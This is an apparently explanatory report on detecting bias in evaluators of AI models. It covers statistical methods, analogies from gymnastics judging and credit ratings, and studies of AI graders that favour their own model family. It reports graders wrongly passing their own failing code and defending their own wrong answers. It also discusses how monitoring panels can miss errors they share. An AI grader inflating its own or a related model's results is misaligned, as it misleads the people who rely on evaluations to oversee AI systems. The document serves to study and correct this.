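In terms of the score model, subtracting B's pass rate from A's removes each evaluator's severity. Subtracting the panel's gap from X's then removes the true difference in quality. Apart from noise, only the bias terms remain, with *P* standing for the panel:

$$(B_{XA}-B_{XB})-(B_{PA}-B_{PB})$$

The 8 points could therefore mean that X is generous to A or harsh to B, or that the panel has the opposite bias. On a dangerous-capability test, where a model passes by completing the dangerous task, the same figures would be evidence that X's grading hurts A.

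The 8-point lean could also be due to chance. With 400 independent runs in each of the four cells, the standard error is about 2.5 points for each pass rate and about 5 for the combined figure. The 95% interval runs from roughly −2 to 18, and a fair evaluator would show a lean at least this large, in either direction, about one time in nine, so the evidence of bias is weak. The monitor would need about 1,200 runs in each cell to have a four-in-five chance of detecting a true lean of 8 points at the usual 5% level.

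Fewer runs are needed if X and the panel grade the same ones. If A's model does unusually well by chance, both sets of grades rise and the effect cancels. The only noise left comes from runs on which X and the panel disagree. Suppose they disagree on 15% of each developer's runs. X passes 11% of A's runs that the panel's majority fails, and fails 4% that the majority passes. For B's runs, the shares are 7% and 8%. The lean is still 8 points, but its standard error is now about 2.7 points, and a fair evaluator would show a lean that large only about one time in 300.

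This assumes that the runs are independent. If the 400 runs are ten attempts at each of 40 tasks, a grader who misreads one task may misjudge all ten attempts, and the data may provide little more information than 40 independent runs.

### The many-facet Rasch model

Pass rates can also suggest bias where there is none. Suppose an evaluator is equally lenient with every developer, multiplying each one's odds of passing by 2.7. A developer that deserves a 50% pass rate gets 73%, a gain of 23 points, while one that deserves 90% gets 96%, a gain of 6. The difference of differences is then 17 points, which looks like bias toward the weaker developer.

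Working with the logarithm of the odds solves this problem, because the same leniency then adds the same amount to everyone. Exam researchers have long done this with the many-facet Rasch model, which extends a model by the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Suppose evaluator *j* uses a rubric with several items to grade run *n* by developer *d*'s model. With an added term for the developer, the model for the grade on item *i* is

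$$\ln\frac{P(\text{grade } k)}{P(\text{grade } k-1)}=\theta_n-\delta_i-\alpha_j-\tau_k-\beta_{jd}$$

Here $\theta_n$ is the quality of the work, $\delta_i$ is how hard it is to score well on the item, $\alpha_j$ is the evaluator's severity, and $\tau_k$ is how hard it is to get from grade *k* − 1 to grade *k*. The interaction term $\beta_{jd}$ is the extra strictness this evaluator applies to this developer. Severity lowers the score in this formula, so a negative $\beta_{jd}$ means the evaluator is raising the developer's grades. X's lean of 8 points comes to about 0.33 on this scale, which is enough to raise a pass rate of 55% to 63%, but would raise a pass rate of 90% only to 93%.

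The statistical model requires overlapping assignments. If X grades only A's runs and Y grades only B's, no calculation can distinguish a strict evaluator from a weak AI model. If X grades A and B while Y grades B and C, the overlap at B puts all three developers on one scale. But the four average scores are then just enough to estimate the developers' relative quality and the evaluators' relative severity, so they can't also reveal bias. If Y grades A as well, the monitor can make one check for bias. When *J* evaluators each grade *D* developers, there are (*J* − 1)(*D* − 1) independent checks, so five evaluators and four developers give 12. Each evaluator can grade a random share of the runs, provided the shares overlap.

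Even with complete data, interaction terms only measure evaluators relative to one another. The usual calculation, applied to the four pass rates above in percentage points for simplicity, gives X a term of +2 for A and −2 for B, and gives the panel −2 and +2. It splits the 8 points evenly between X and the panel because the four rates can't show which of them is biased. If the monitor enters the panel's nine members separately and they agree with one another, X is the more likely source of the difference, unless the nine share a bias.

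### Applications to AI graders

AI graders differ in severity. In *CyclicJudge* (2026), five AI graders scored the answers of five models on two benchmarks, and in all ten comparisons their average scores differed by far more than chance would explain. A difference in severity alone doesn't show that a grader favours a particular developer.

In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) looked for something closer to favouritism. They had nine AI models rate the hatefulness of social media comments on a ten-item questionnaire, and fixed the comments' true scores in advance using ratings from more than 11,000 people. They then used interaction terms to estimate how each model's severity changed with the group a comment targeted. The change was significant for 82 of the 126 combinations of model and group, while chance would produce about 13 even at a loose 10% level. All nine models rated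 comments targeting Muslims as more hateful than their general severity predicted. A monitor could fit the same statistical model with the developer in place of the targeted group. But people wrote these comments, so the study shows that the method works on AI graders, not whether they favour particular developers.

*Who Judges Matters* (Awuni, Achenie and colleagues, 2026) is the closest study to a comparison of developers. It used four families of openly available models, Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Yi, both as graders and as candidates. Every grader compared every pair of families on 194 prompts, seeing the two answers in both orders, which made 9,312 judgments. An obvious measure of favouritism, which compares a grader's support for its own family with its support for the others, mostly reflected the quality of the answers. Its correlation with the strength of each family's answers was 0.95.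 By this measure, Qwen looked heavily biased, at 16 points, and Yi looked fair.

Awuni and colleagues corrected this by comparing different graders' support for the same family. The Qwen grader gave Qwen's answers 62.0% support, while the other three graders gave them 54.4% on average. The Yi grader gave Yi's answers 49.7%, while the others averaged 42.1%. Both graders therefore leaned toward their own family by 7.6 points, but the Yi grader's bias had been hidden because Yi's answers were weak. Across the four families, the lean ranged from 3.4 to 8.4 points.

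Those figures somewhat overstate how far each grader departs from neutrality, because the comparison panel consisted of rivals. A Llama grader that favours Llama necessarily supports Qwen less, which makes the Qwen grader look more generous to Qwen. If all four graders favour their own family equally, a quarter of each measured bias comes from the rivals' biases.

### Gymnastics judges

Sports federations have used comparisons like these for years. The international gymnastics federation began work on its Judge Evaluation Program in 2006. In *Judging the Judges*, Mercier and Heiniger (2018) rebuilt the program's statistics using about 118,000 marks from 21 competitions held between 2013 and 2016. A typical panel has five judges and two reference judges, who each mark a routine's execution from 0 to 10. The program uses the panel's median mark as a stand-in for the routine's true quality.

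Judges agree much more closely about excellent routines than about mediocre ones. In men's artistic gymnastics the typical error is 0.31 points for a routine worth 7.0 and 0.09 for one worth 9.5. A mark 0.3 too high is therefore ordinary for the weaker routine, but more than three times the typical error for the better one. To put all errors on one scale, Mercier and Heiniger divide each by the typical error for a routine of that quality. For judge *j*, with mark $s_{p,j}$ for performance *p*, median $c_p$ and typical error $\sigma(c_p)$, the overall inaccuracy is

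$$M_j=\sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{p=1}^{n}\left(\frac{s_{p,j}-c_p}{\sigma(c_p)}\right)^2}$$

A perfect judge has an inaccuracy figure of 0, and an average judge has one near 1. The program flags any mark that differs from the median by more than twice the judge's own usual error. This flags about 5% of marks. Accurate judges therefore can't favour a competitor by much without being flagged. An erratic judge may rarely be flagged, so the federation also has to check the inaccuracy figure.

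Heiniger and Mercier (2018), in *National Bias of International Gymnastics Judges during the 2013–2016 Olympic Cycle*, used the same errors to measure national bias. They subtracted each judge's general tendency to mark high or low, then estimated how much extra the judge gave to compatriots. This is a difference of differences, with the judge as evaluator X and the compatriots as developer A. The table gives the results as multiples of the typical judging error, with standard errors in brackets.

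| Discipline | All gymnasts | Top eight in finals |
|---|---|---|
| Men's artistic | 0.43 (0.03) | 0.68 (0.11) |
| Women's artistic | 0.28 (0.04) | 0.55 (0.13) |
| Aerobic | 0.25 (0.07) | 0.50 (0.15) |
| Rhythmic | 0.34 (0.05) | 0.30 (0.19) |
| Acrobatic | 0.04 (0.06) | 0.08 (0.27) |
| Trampoline | −0.05 (0.05) | 0.02 (0.12) |

Judges in four of the six disciplines favoured their compatriots, and in three of those the bias was larger where medals were at stake. The evidence for this increase is only suggestive, because it is about two standard errors in each of the artistic disciplines and less in aerobic gymnastics. The increase is also measured relative to judges' typical error, which shrinks as routines improve. For the best men in finals, the bias amounted to between 0.06 and 0.15 points. Judges did not significantly mark down their compatriots' closest rivals.

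The data are much less informative about individual judges. Only 909 of the 46,748 marks in men's artistic gymnastics went to a judge's compatriot. A monitor would need about 43 such marks from a judge of average accuracy to have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of 0.43. Some judges nevertheless had a statistically significant bias two to three times the typical error, and Heiniger and Mercier thought that these judges should probably never judge again. A country's average bias is a poor guide to its individual judges. South Korea's average was 0.71 and the Netherlands' was −0.12, but both countries had good and bad judges. One very biased Korean judge and two unusually harsh Dutch judges accounted for part of the difference.

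In finals that combine all the apparatus, removing the compatriot judges' marks changed the ranking 42% of the time but changed the medallists only once. Some of those changes would probably have happened even if those judges had been fair, since dropping a fair judge's marks can also reorder gymnasts who are nearly tied.

### Credit ratings and the business at stake

Credit ratings are closer to AI assessment than gymnastics judging is, because gymnasts don't pay their judges. Companies that sell bonds pay Standard & Poor's (S&P) to rate them, while investors pay a smaller agency, Egan-Jones. The economists Günter Strobl and Han Xia compared the two agencies' ratings in a 2012 paper. Egan-Jones, which has an obvious interest in the result, excerpts the paper in its *Federal Reserve & Academic Studies*.

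Strobl and Xia found that S&P's rating was more likely to exceed Egan-Jones's when S&P had a stronger reason to please the client. They identified such clients by three features: more short-term debt, a newly appointed chief executive or finance chief, and a smaller share of past bond issues rated by S&P. Each plausibly means that S&P has more business to win or lose, because short-term debt needs frequent replacement, a new executive may reconsider which agencies to hire, and a firm that has often used other agencies may do so again. The three features had no detectable link to the firms' borrowing costs, which suggests that investors may not have noticed the inflated ratings.

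Doctors call this pattern dose-response, because the effect grows with the dose. It is stronger evidence than a plain gap, which could exist just because one agency is stricter or has different information. Neither of those would explain why the gap grows with the business at stake, unless it happened to vary in the same way. The plain gap is also misleading here. Qin and Zhou, in *Are investor‐paid credit ratings superior?*, found that S&P was stricter and more accurate than Egan-Jones, whereas Fitch, which issuers also pay, was less strict. That is compatible with Strobl and Xia's finding, since an agency can be strict in general and still go easier on the clients who matter most to its business.

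Gaps between S&P's and Egan-Jones's ratings may also have causes other than favouritism. Qin and Zhou also found that Egan-Jones updates its ratings more often. A firm that has just replaced its chief executive may be in trouble, and if Egan-Jones downgrades it first, a gap opens for a while even if S&P favours nobody. The same could be true of firms with heavy short-term debt. The difference in how often the agencies update is a less natural explanation for the finding about past bond issues.

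A monitor can sometimes distinguish between two explanations by finding cases where they predict different results. Ratings agencies had argued that some issuers were more opaque and harder to rate. According to Fortune's *Report accuses Moody's of ratings bias* (2011), the professors who studied Moody's reasoned that simple pools of mortgages or credit card debt should then have received less inflated ratings than complex companies. The pools instead received more generous ratings, and ratings were more generous for the types of client that brought in more revenue.

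Causation can also run the other way, because clients may take more business to agencies that already favour them. *Do Bond Issuers Shop for Favorable Credit Ratings?* found that agencies with a positive bias toward a firm were more likely to rate its new bonds. Tracking how an evaluator's scores for the same client change when its financial interest in that client changes is therefore more convincing than comparing different clients. The asset manager Mirova summarises a study that did this after Moody's and S&P bought companies that rate firms on environmental and social conduct. Before the purchases, scores for the new owners' credit-rating clients had moved in line with other firms' scores. Afterwards they rose, by 0.214 for the third of clients with the closest relationships and by 0.108 for the third with the weakest.

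*Who Prices Credit Rating Inflation?* (Herpfer and Maturana, 2025) studied loans whose interest rate rises if the borrower is downgraded. Rating agencies were slower to downgrade firms when a downgrade would raise their costs, and the effect was stronger for the agencies' most profitable clients.

For AI evaluators, the business at stake could be measured by the share of an evaluator's income that comes from a developer, or by how soon a contract is up for renewal. Suppose an evaluator favors four developers by 1, 3, 6 and 9 points, and they supply 0%, 10%, 20% and 30% of its income, respectively. The favoritism then rises by 2.7 points for every 10 percentage points of income. If the four estimates of favoritism have independent standard errors of 2.7 points each, the standard error of that slope is 1.2 points, and a fair evaluator would show a trend at least that steep, in either direction,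 about one time in 40. But with only four developers, any other factor that ranks them in the same order, such as how long the evaluator has worked with each, would fit just as well. None of the AI studies above measured the business at stake, so they cannot show whether it affects AI assessments as it seems to affect credit ratings.

### When the comparison misleads

The difference of differences cannot reveal a bias that X and the panel share. If only the panel favors A, a fair X looks biased toward B. Mercier and Heiniger warn of the same problem in gymnastics, where a judge who disagrees with the panel may be the only accurate one. The federation had given extra power to reference judges it picked, but they were no more accurate than the other judges.

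Agreement within a panel of graders doesn't rule out errors that they share. In *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) fitted the many-facet Rasch model separately to the scores that 17 AI graders and eight human raters gave the same 1,600 news summaries. The AI panel distinguished good summaries from bad ones more consistently than the humans did, with a reliability of 0.95 against 0.86. But the two panels' estimates of quality correlated at only 0.37. The correlation rose to 0.69 when the researchers kept only the larger AI models and the human experts, which still leaves plenty of room for errors that the AI graders share.

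Monitors can reduce this risk by including work with a settled reference score. Sachdeva and Boudol fixed the comments' scores from human ratings, which let them see that all nine AI models were unusually quick to find hatred in comments about Muslims. If they had used the AI ratings alone, this shared tendency would have made those comments look more hateful. But the human raters, rather than the models, may have been biased.

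It also helps to choose panel members with different interests, though perhaps none will be neutral. *Investor-Paid Credit Ratings and Conflicts of Interest* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) describes an experiment in which participants acting as an investor-paid agency rated a company higher when an important client had bet on its success, and lower when the client had bet against it. An AI evaluator that works for insurers or a rival developer would have its own reasons to be biased.

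An evaluator's bias is harder to assess when it grades only one developer. If an organisation has staff inside A's offices and grades nobody else, a monitor can't separate its general severity from its bias toward A. Comparing its grades with an outside panel's doesn't help, because an evaluator that is more generous than the panel to A might be equally generous to B. Giving it some of B's runs to grade would help, preferably with runs assigned to evaluators at random, since a developer that chooses its own evaluators can choose friendly ones. The bond-shopping study found that pattern strongest among bonds with only one rating, where a monitor has no second rating to compare.

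Specialists may also see real differences in quality that others miss. Suppose A's model checks its work carefully, and X sees this in the full logs and gives it credit, while the panel sees only the final answers. X's lean toward A is then at least partly correct. Giving the panel the same logs would test this, because a lean that comes from extra information should shrink once everyone has it. A lean that remains may still be innocent. For example, X may prefer short answers, which A's model happens to give. If the rubric doesn't reward brevity, this is an error in A's favour whatever X's motive, and hiding the developer's name won't remove it.

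Later outcomes can help show whether an evaluator was perceptive or generous. *Ratings Quality and Borrowing Choice* allows for honest disagreement between S&P and Egan-Jones about a firm. But among firms with the same S&P rating, those that S&P had rated higher than Egan-Jones did were riskier, so part of the gap was probably inflation. A similar check for AI would measure how often programs by A's model break in use when X passed them and the panel failed them. That rate should be compared with the rate for B's programs that X passed and the panel failed, because the two should be about equal if X holds both developers to one standard. A higher rate than for programs that both X and the panel passed would prove little by itself, since even an honest evaluator's disputed cases are likely to be weaker.

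## AI graders that favour their own model family

In the comparison by Awuni and colleagues, each of four AI graders supported answers from its own model family more than the other graders did, without being asked to. Researchers call this family preference, or self-preference when a model grades its own output. This matters for monitoring because developers sometimes use their own models as graders. For example, OpenAI published the medical benchmark HealthBench in 2025 with its own GPT-4.1 as the standard grader.

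In the score model, family preference adds to the evaluator-by-developer term whenever the grader and the graded model come from the same company. The higher score helps the developer except on dangerous-capability tests, where the developer wants a low score.

### Where the preference comes from

A grader may recognise its own work. In *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models*, Pombal, Rei and Martins (2026) asked nine openly available models from 2025 whether they had written various pieces of code, and compared the answers with the models' grades for code that fails its tests. When a model recognised failing code as its own, it wrongly passed that code 1.9 times as often as failing code from unrelated models. When it didn't recognise its own failing code, it passed that code only 0.7 times as often as the unrelated models' code.

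Graders' ability to recognise their own family's text can't fully explain their bias. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) trained small "student" models on text written by larger ones. The larger models graded their own students generously, but did little better than guessing at which work was their students'. A simple text classifier could tell three students' answers apart 82% of the time, so each student had picked up a distinctive style from its teacher. A grader can evidently respond to that style without being able to identify its source.

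Graders may favour their own family's answers because those answers are familiar. A language model assigns a probability to each successive token, which is a word or part of a word, so researchers can measure how predictable a text is to the model. Awuni and colleagues used graders from 2024, which gave a typical token a probability of about 50% in their own family's answers and about 25% in other families' answers. When the researchers adjusted for predictability, the link between shared family and support shrank by 61%. That doesn't prove that familiarity caused the preference, because good answers may also be easier to predict. Pombal and colleagues still found a ratio of about 1.5 on code when they looked only at the quarter of outputs that were most predictable to each grader.

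A grader and the model it grades may also share a misunderstanding. For example, a model might misread a programming problem and write code that solves a slightly different one. If the same model grades the code, it may misread the problem again and conclude that the code is correct. This error benefits the developer even if the grader does not favour its own style. Models with more similar training are likely to share more of these errors.

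### The false-pass ratio

Pombal and colleagues built their measure from the false-pass rate, which is the share an evaluator passes among cases that should fail. If $F_{jg}$ is grader *j*'s false-pass rate on the outputs of model *g*, the ratio for self-preference is

$$R_{\text{self}}(j)=\frac{F_{jj}}{\frac{1}{|U_j|}\sum_{g\in U_j}F_{jg}}$$

where $U_j$ is the set of models from other families. Dividing by the rate on unrelated models' outputs allows for graders that are lenient with everyone. A value of 1 means no self-preference, and a value of 2 means that the grader wrongly passes its own failures twice as often as other families' failures. The family version keeps the same denominator but replaces $F_{jj}$ with the grader's average false-pass rate on its relatives' outputs, leaving out its own:

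$$R_{\text{fam}}(j)=\frac{\frac{1}{|K_j|}\sum_{g\in K_j}F_{jg}}{\frac{1}{|U_j|}\sum_{g\in U_j}F_{jg}}$$

Here $K_j$ is the set of relatives.

The calculation requires knowing which outputs really fail, so the researchers chose two benchmarks that a program can check. IFEval has 541 prompts with instructions such as "no commas", and LiveCodeBench supplied 177 programming problems, each with many hidden tests. The graders judged whether each answer followed each instruction or passed each test, and the researchers compared their verdicts with the program's. Twelve models from 2025 graded one another and themselves: three sizes of Gemma 3, three of Qwen 3, two Llama 4 models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5, and OpenAI's GPT-5 and gpt-oss-120B.

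On LiveCodeBench, eight of the twelve graders had a ratio significantly above 1. GPT-5's was by far the highest, at 20.15 (95% interval 16.6 to 24.6). The interval is probably too narrow, because it treats the tests as independent even though each problem has about 32 of them. OpenAI's models also had high family ratios. GPT-5 wrongly passed gpt-oss-120B's failures at 11.9 times the rate for unrelated models, and gpt-oss-120B wrongly passed GPT-5's at 9.0 times the rate. Replacing a grader with another model from the same developer would therefore not have made the grading independent.

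Not every grader showed the bias. Gemma 3 12B had a ratio of 0.97 on LiveCodeBench and the largest Qwen had 0.83, though both intervals include 1. On IFEval, eleven graders had ratios above 1, but only two were significantly above it. GPT-5's ratio of 1.47 had a wide interval, from 0.48 to 2.53, because GPT-5 had failed only 32 instructions and wrongly passed itself on seven of them.

GPT-5's ratio on LiveCodeBench might reflect its ability rather than favouritism. A strong model fails mostly on hard problems, where mistakes are subtle, while weaker models also make obvious mistakes that any grader can catch. Pombal and colleagues tested this by comparing GPT-5 with one other model at a time, using only tests that both had failed. GPT-5 still passed its own failures 5.5 times as often as Claude Sonnet 4.5's and 12.3 times as often as the largest Qwen's. Difficulty seems to matter more for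 gpt-oss-120B, whose ratio fell from 6.0 to 1.1 in one group of hard-to-grade answers but stayed well above 1 in some others.

### What a ratio of 20 does to a score

A ratio can be huge simply because its denominator is tiny. Suppose a grader wrongly passes one in 1,000 of unrelated models' failures and one in 50 of its own. The ratio is 20, but if the grader's own model fails 10% of its tests, the extra leniency adds less than a fifth of a point to its score. More generally, the points that self-preference adds are

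$$\text{added points}=\text{percentage of tests failed}\times(F_{jj}-\bar F_{jU})$$

where $\bar F_{jU}$ is the average false-pass rate on unrelated models' outputs. The table applies this formula to six of the LiveCodeBench graders, using error rates from Pombal and colleagues. It leaves out correct answers that the graders wrongly failed.

| Grader | Own failures passed | Unrelated models' failures passed | Ratio | Points added to own score |
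|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 38.0% | 1.9% | 20.15 | 2 |
| gpt-oss-120B | 19.9% | 3.3% | 5.97 | 2 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 29.7% | 16.6% | 1.78 | 2 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 77.8% | 57.9% | 1.34 | 7 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 59.7% | 61.5% | 0.97 | −1 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 6.3% | 7.6% | 0.83 | 0 |

As a grader, GPT-5 passed 128 of its own 337 failures, a serious error rate, but it had failed only about 6% of the tests. Llama 4 Maverick had failed 36%, so its self-preference added more than three times as many points to its own score as GPT-5's did, even though its self-preference ratio was only 1.34.

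A lenient grader can't have a high ratio, because no false-pass rate can exceed 100%. A grader that wrongly passes 57.9% of unrelated failures can reach a ratio of at most 1.73, while GPT-5, which wrongly passes 1.9%, could have reached about 53. A monitor who ranked graders by the ratio alone would therefore tend to flag the accurate ones as biased. Small samples make this problem worse. Among the LiveCodeBench answers that were easiest to grade, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had a ratio of 93, with an interval from 30 to 6,939.

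A monitor needs both error rates and the number of failures behind them. The ratio of the error rates can indicate that a grader treats its own work differently, and the gap in percentage points shows whether the difference could change a ranking or push a model over a threshold.

### HealthBench, where no program can check the answers

HealthBench has 5,000 medical conversations and more than 48,000 criteria, some of them subjective, such as whether an answer communicates well. A program can't judge those, so Pombal and colleagues used the majority verdict of five large models from different families as the reference. They again calculated a difference of differences, subtracting the reference score from the score each grader gave a model, then subtracting that grader's average difference across all twelve models.

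By this measure, GPT-5 overrated itself by 4.6 points on a 100-point scale, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 overrated itself by 1.5. The small Gemma 3 4B overrated itself the most, by 10.9 points, and also overrated the two larger models in its family by 8.5 and 5.8. But six other graders, including those two models, also overrated Gemma 3 4B, by 3 to 5 points. Part of the 10.9 points may therefore reflect a general tendency of weaker graders to miss faults in weak answers.

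Six of the twelve graders had a false-pass ratio at or below 1 on HealthBench. The two Llama 4 models, at 0.71 and 0.80, clearly graded themselves more strictly than others. gpt-oss-120B's ratio of 1.00 is less reassuring, because the model was one of the five that set the reference, so its own errors helped define the right answer. When the researchers removed its family from the reference, its ratio rose to 1.26, and GPT-5's rose from 1.54 to 1.67. The Llama ratios barely changed.

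Self-preference was also stronger on criteria about communication and emergency referrals than on most others, although the estimates are imprecise. A benchmark's overall figure could hide a strong bias in the parts that depend most on judgement.

### Human scores and gold judgments

A monitor can also compare an AI grader with people. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, collected human ratings of 5,364 answers from nine models and had the same nine models grade them. The models dated from 2023 and 2024. Three people rated each answer on up to six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. The researchers then fitted a regression:

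$$\tilde S=\alpha+\delta_j+\beta_j S+\gamma_j\,\mathbf 1[\text{own}]+\lambda_{F(j)}\,\mathbf 1[\text{relative}]+\eta_d+\varepsilon$$

Here $\tilde S$ is the AI grader's score and $S$ is the average human score for the same answer. The overall level of scores is $\alpha$, the grader's severity is $\delta_j$, and $\beta_j$ measures how closely the grader's scores follow the human scores. The term $\eta_d$ allows for differences between the qualities being graded. Self-preference, $\gamma_j$, is the extra score a grader gives its own answers compared with others that people rated equally good. Family preference, $\lambda_{F(j)}$, is the equivalent extra score for answers from other models in its family.

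GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet both favoured their own answers, while Llama 3 8B gave its own answers lower scores, mainly on faithfulness to the source text. The GPT and Claude graders also favoured other models from their own families, but the Llama and Mistral graders did not. The effects were small, around 0.02 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the strongest models' scores differed by about the same amount.

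Unlike the ratio, the regression measures the effect directly in points, which is an advantage, but it relies on human scores as a measure of quality. The raters' agreement beyond chance averaged only 0.28, where 1 is perfect. If the ratings miss real differences in quality, a model whose answers are better than their ratings may look biased when it gives itself a higher score. The results still held when the researchers replaced the human scores with those of AI graders from a family they had removed from the comparison. Awuni and colleagues also adjusted for human verdicts in their own data, and the family effect did not shrink.

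Human ratings are expensive, so *Beyond the Surface* (Chen, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used three AI models instead: GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 1.5 Flash and DeepSeek-V3. Their combined verdict is called the "gold judgment". The paper measures a model's bias as the share of comparisons in which the model picks its own answers, minus the share those answers win under the gold judgment.

Subtracting the rate at which the gold judgment prefers a model's answers can reverse a finding of bias. Qwen2.5-72B preferred its own answers to those of Llama 3.1 70B 52.3% of the time, less often than the gold judgment did (54.5%). It looks slightly biased only when compared with the Llama model, which preferred Qwen's answers 50.0% of the time. Small models did much worse. Qwen2.5-0.5B preferred its own answers 41.7 percentage points more often than the gold judgment did, compared with 2.1 points for the 14-billion-parameter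 version.

The gold judgment is too uncertain to support conclusions about differences as small as 2 points. It agreed with people on 74% of 100 pairs of answers, compared with about 54% expected by chance given the same overall win rates. If a grader and the gold judgment disagree on a quarter of 500 questions, the standard error of the difference between their win rates is about 2.2 points. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) reused the data and found that the three gold models mostly agreed with one another, though they may share mistakes.

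### Preference passed on through training data

A grader can also favour another company's model if that model was trained on the grader's output. In *Preference Leakage*, Li and colleagues had three 2024 models, GPT-4o, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Llama 3.3 70B, answer the same 30,000 prompts. They trained a separate student model on each set of answers, starting from the same base model each time, then had the three original models compare the students.

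The bias score is based on how far the win rate a student gets from its own teacher exceeds the average of that rate and the rate it gets from the rival teacher. This difference is calculated as a percentage of the average for each student, and the score is the mean of the two percentages. For example, if each teacher prefers its own student 62% of the time, each student gets 62% from its own teacher and 38% from the rival. The average is 50%, so the bias score is 24%.

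The score for students of GPT-4o and Gemini was about 24% with one base model and 28% with another. For Llama and Gemini it was 16% and 22%, and for GPT-4o and Llama it was close to zero. Either Gemini caused most of the bias, or GPT-4o and Llama had such similar preferences that neither could distinguish its own student's style from the other's. Like the gap between evaluator X and the panel, the score doesn't show which grader is biased.

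Graders were more biased when they were more closely related to the teacher, the model whose text was used to train the model being graded. With GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash as teachers, the bias score was 24% when the teacher itself did the grading, 9% with closely related versions, and 3% with older generations of the same family. Bias also rose with the share of the teacher's text in the training data, with no safe minimum. It was strongest on subjective tasks such as writing, and weakest in mathematics.

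A developer's name is an unreliable guide to which graders are related to a model. A rival's grader could favour a company's model if that model was trained on the rival's output, and outsiders often couldn't tell because most developers don't disclose their training data. Two models with the same brand name may also have little in common if they are several generations apart.

### When a model is right to prefer itself

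A grader is sometimes right to prefer its own answer. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Do LLM Evaluators Prefer Themselves for a Reason?*, tested 11 graders from the Qwen2.5, Llama 3 and Gemma 2 families on mathematics, factual questions and code, where answers can be checked. To separate deserved from undeserved preference, they looked at pairs with one correct and one incorrect answer. When the strongest Qwen model preferred its own answer on the mathematics test, that answer was correct 97% of the time. The figure for the strongest Llama model was 95%.

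Those figures are weaker evidence in favour of AI graders than they appear, because they mostly reflect how often the models were correct in the first place. When the Qwen model's own answer was wrong and the other was right, it still chose its own 86% of the time. A model can do this and still be right in most of the cases where it prefers itself. Suppose only its answer is correct in 960 of 1,000 pairs, and only the other answer is correct in the remaining 40. If it prefers its own answer in all 960 of the first group and 34 of the second, it is right in 960 of 994 cases where it prefers itself, or 97%.

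Better models tended to be more accurate graders overall, but on mathematics and factual questions they were also more likely to defend their own mistakes. The 86% figure matters more to a monitor than overall accuracy does, because a grader can give a false pass only when the graded answer is wrong. By itself, though, the figure doesn't show that the model favours its own work, since it might have accepted the same wrong answer from another source. The false-pass ratio is a better test of this because it compares a grader's errors on its own output with its errors on other models' output.

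A model can also favour itself without ranking itself highly. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) compared graders on medical questions. Qwen's answers came first in fewer than 1% of judgments, but Qwen ranked its own answers higher than the outside graders did, a bias that a count of first places would have missed.

### Blinding, panels and other remedies

Hiding the author's name is the easiest safeguard, but *The Judge Is Not Impartial* found that it removed only about 8% of the bias. That fits the other evidence of bias, since the grading prompts that Pombal and colleagues published contain no author names, and the teachers in *Preference Leakage* couldn't identify their students. Hiding names is still worth doing because human evaluators may react more strongly to them, but a monitor shouldn't accept it as proof that an AI grader is neutral.

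Rewriting answers in a common style removes more of the cues. Chen, Wang and colleagues found that the bias of Llama 3.1 8B fell from 18.7 points to 7.2 when DeepSeek-V3 rewrote both models' answers in one style. In *Preference Leakage*, removing stylistic features cut the bias score from 17.5% to 9.0% for the GPT and Gemini pair, but only from 18.8% to 14.6% for Llama and Gemini. In a separate trial on comparisons that people had labelled, paraphrasing didn't help. Rewriting can also change what the test measures, for instance if clear writing is part of what makes an answer good.

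A panel of graders from different families reduces the influence of any one of them. Pombal and colleagues took the majority vote of five large models, each from a different family. On LiveCodeBench, this cut the ratio for GPT-5's output from 20.15 to 4.18 and for Claude Sonnet 4.5's from 1.78 to 1.29. The ratio for Llama 4 Maverick's output fell from 1.34 to 0.48, so the panel was stricter with Maverick's failures than with those of other families.

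GPT-5 had only one vote in five, so it could not have passed its own failures alone. The remaining ratio of 4.18 means that at least two other graders often made the same mistake, perhaps because GPT-5's errors are hard to spot. The paper attributes the panels' success mainly to accurate members, and much less to including several model families. But its regression predicts the average of the members' individual ratios rather than the ratio of the panel's combined verdict, so it doesn't test which panels work best.

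The make-up of a panel of AI graders can change which candidate wins. Awuni and colleagues compared a balanced panel of graders from four model families with panels in which one grader shared a family with one of the two candidates, and 18.5% of the outcomes differed. Family preference may not explain all of these changes, because showing the same two answers in the opposite order also changed the winner in 55% of cases. A monitor should therefore check the effect of order separately, or it may confuse a preference for the first answer with a preference for a developer.

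Dropping the criteria on which graders disagree also reduced self-preference on IFEval. This removes many cases where a grader is the only one to pass its own failed output, but it leaves the errors that graders share. Pombal and colleagues looked at criteria that all twelve models had failed, where every pass is a mistake, and found that the five largest graders made the same mistakes more often than chance would explain. Filtering by agreement may also remove subjective criteria that the benchmark needs.

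Having a grader reason before it gives a verdict has produced mixed results. In experiments by Chen, Wei and colleagues, longer reasoning made models less likely to choose their own wrong answers. When Pombal and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 explicit reasoning settings on IFEval, its accuracy rose from 84% to about 92%, but its false-pass ratio also rose, from 0.98 to about 1.6. These results may be compatible. If reasoning removes a larger share of the false passes on other models' work than on the grader's own, the ratio rises even though the grader improves on both.

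The most direct remedy is to keep a model from grading its own family. Every candidate should still be graded by the same models, so that a harsh or lenient grader affects all candidates alike. A panel comparing OpenAI's and Anthropic's models would therefore include neither company's models, and preferably no models trained heavily on their output. Such a panel may be weaker than the models it grades and may miss their subtler errors.

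If a monitor has to use a related grader, it can measure the grader's bias and subtract it, as Spiliopoulou and colleagues suggest. In *Preference Leakage*, a correction based on a separate set of examples was the best of the five remedies tried on human-labelled comparisons. It reduced the gap between errors in favour of the grader's students and errors against them from 17.8 points to 7.3. Such a correction applies only to the kinds of task on which someone has measured the bias, and it can become outdated if the developer changes the grader's version without notice.

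## Patterns in appeals, exclusions and re-runs

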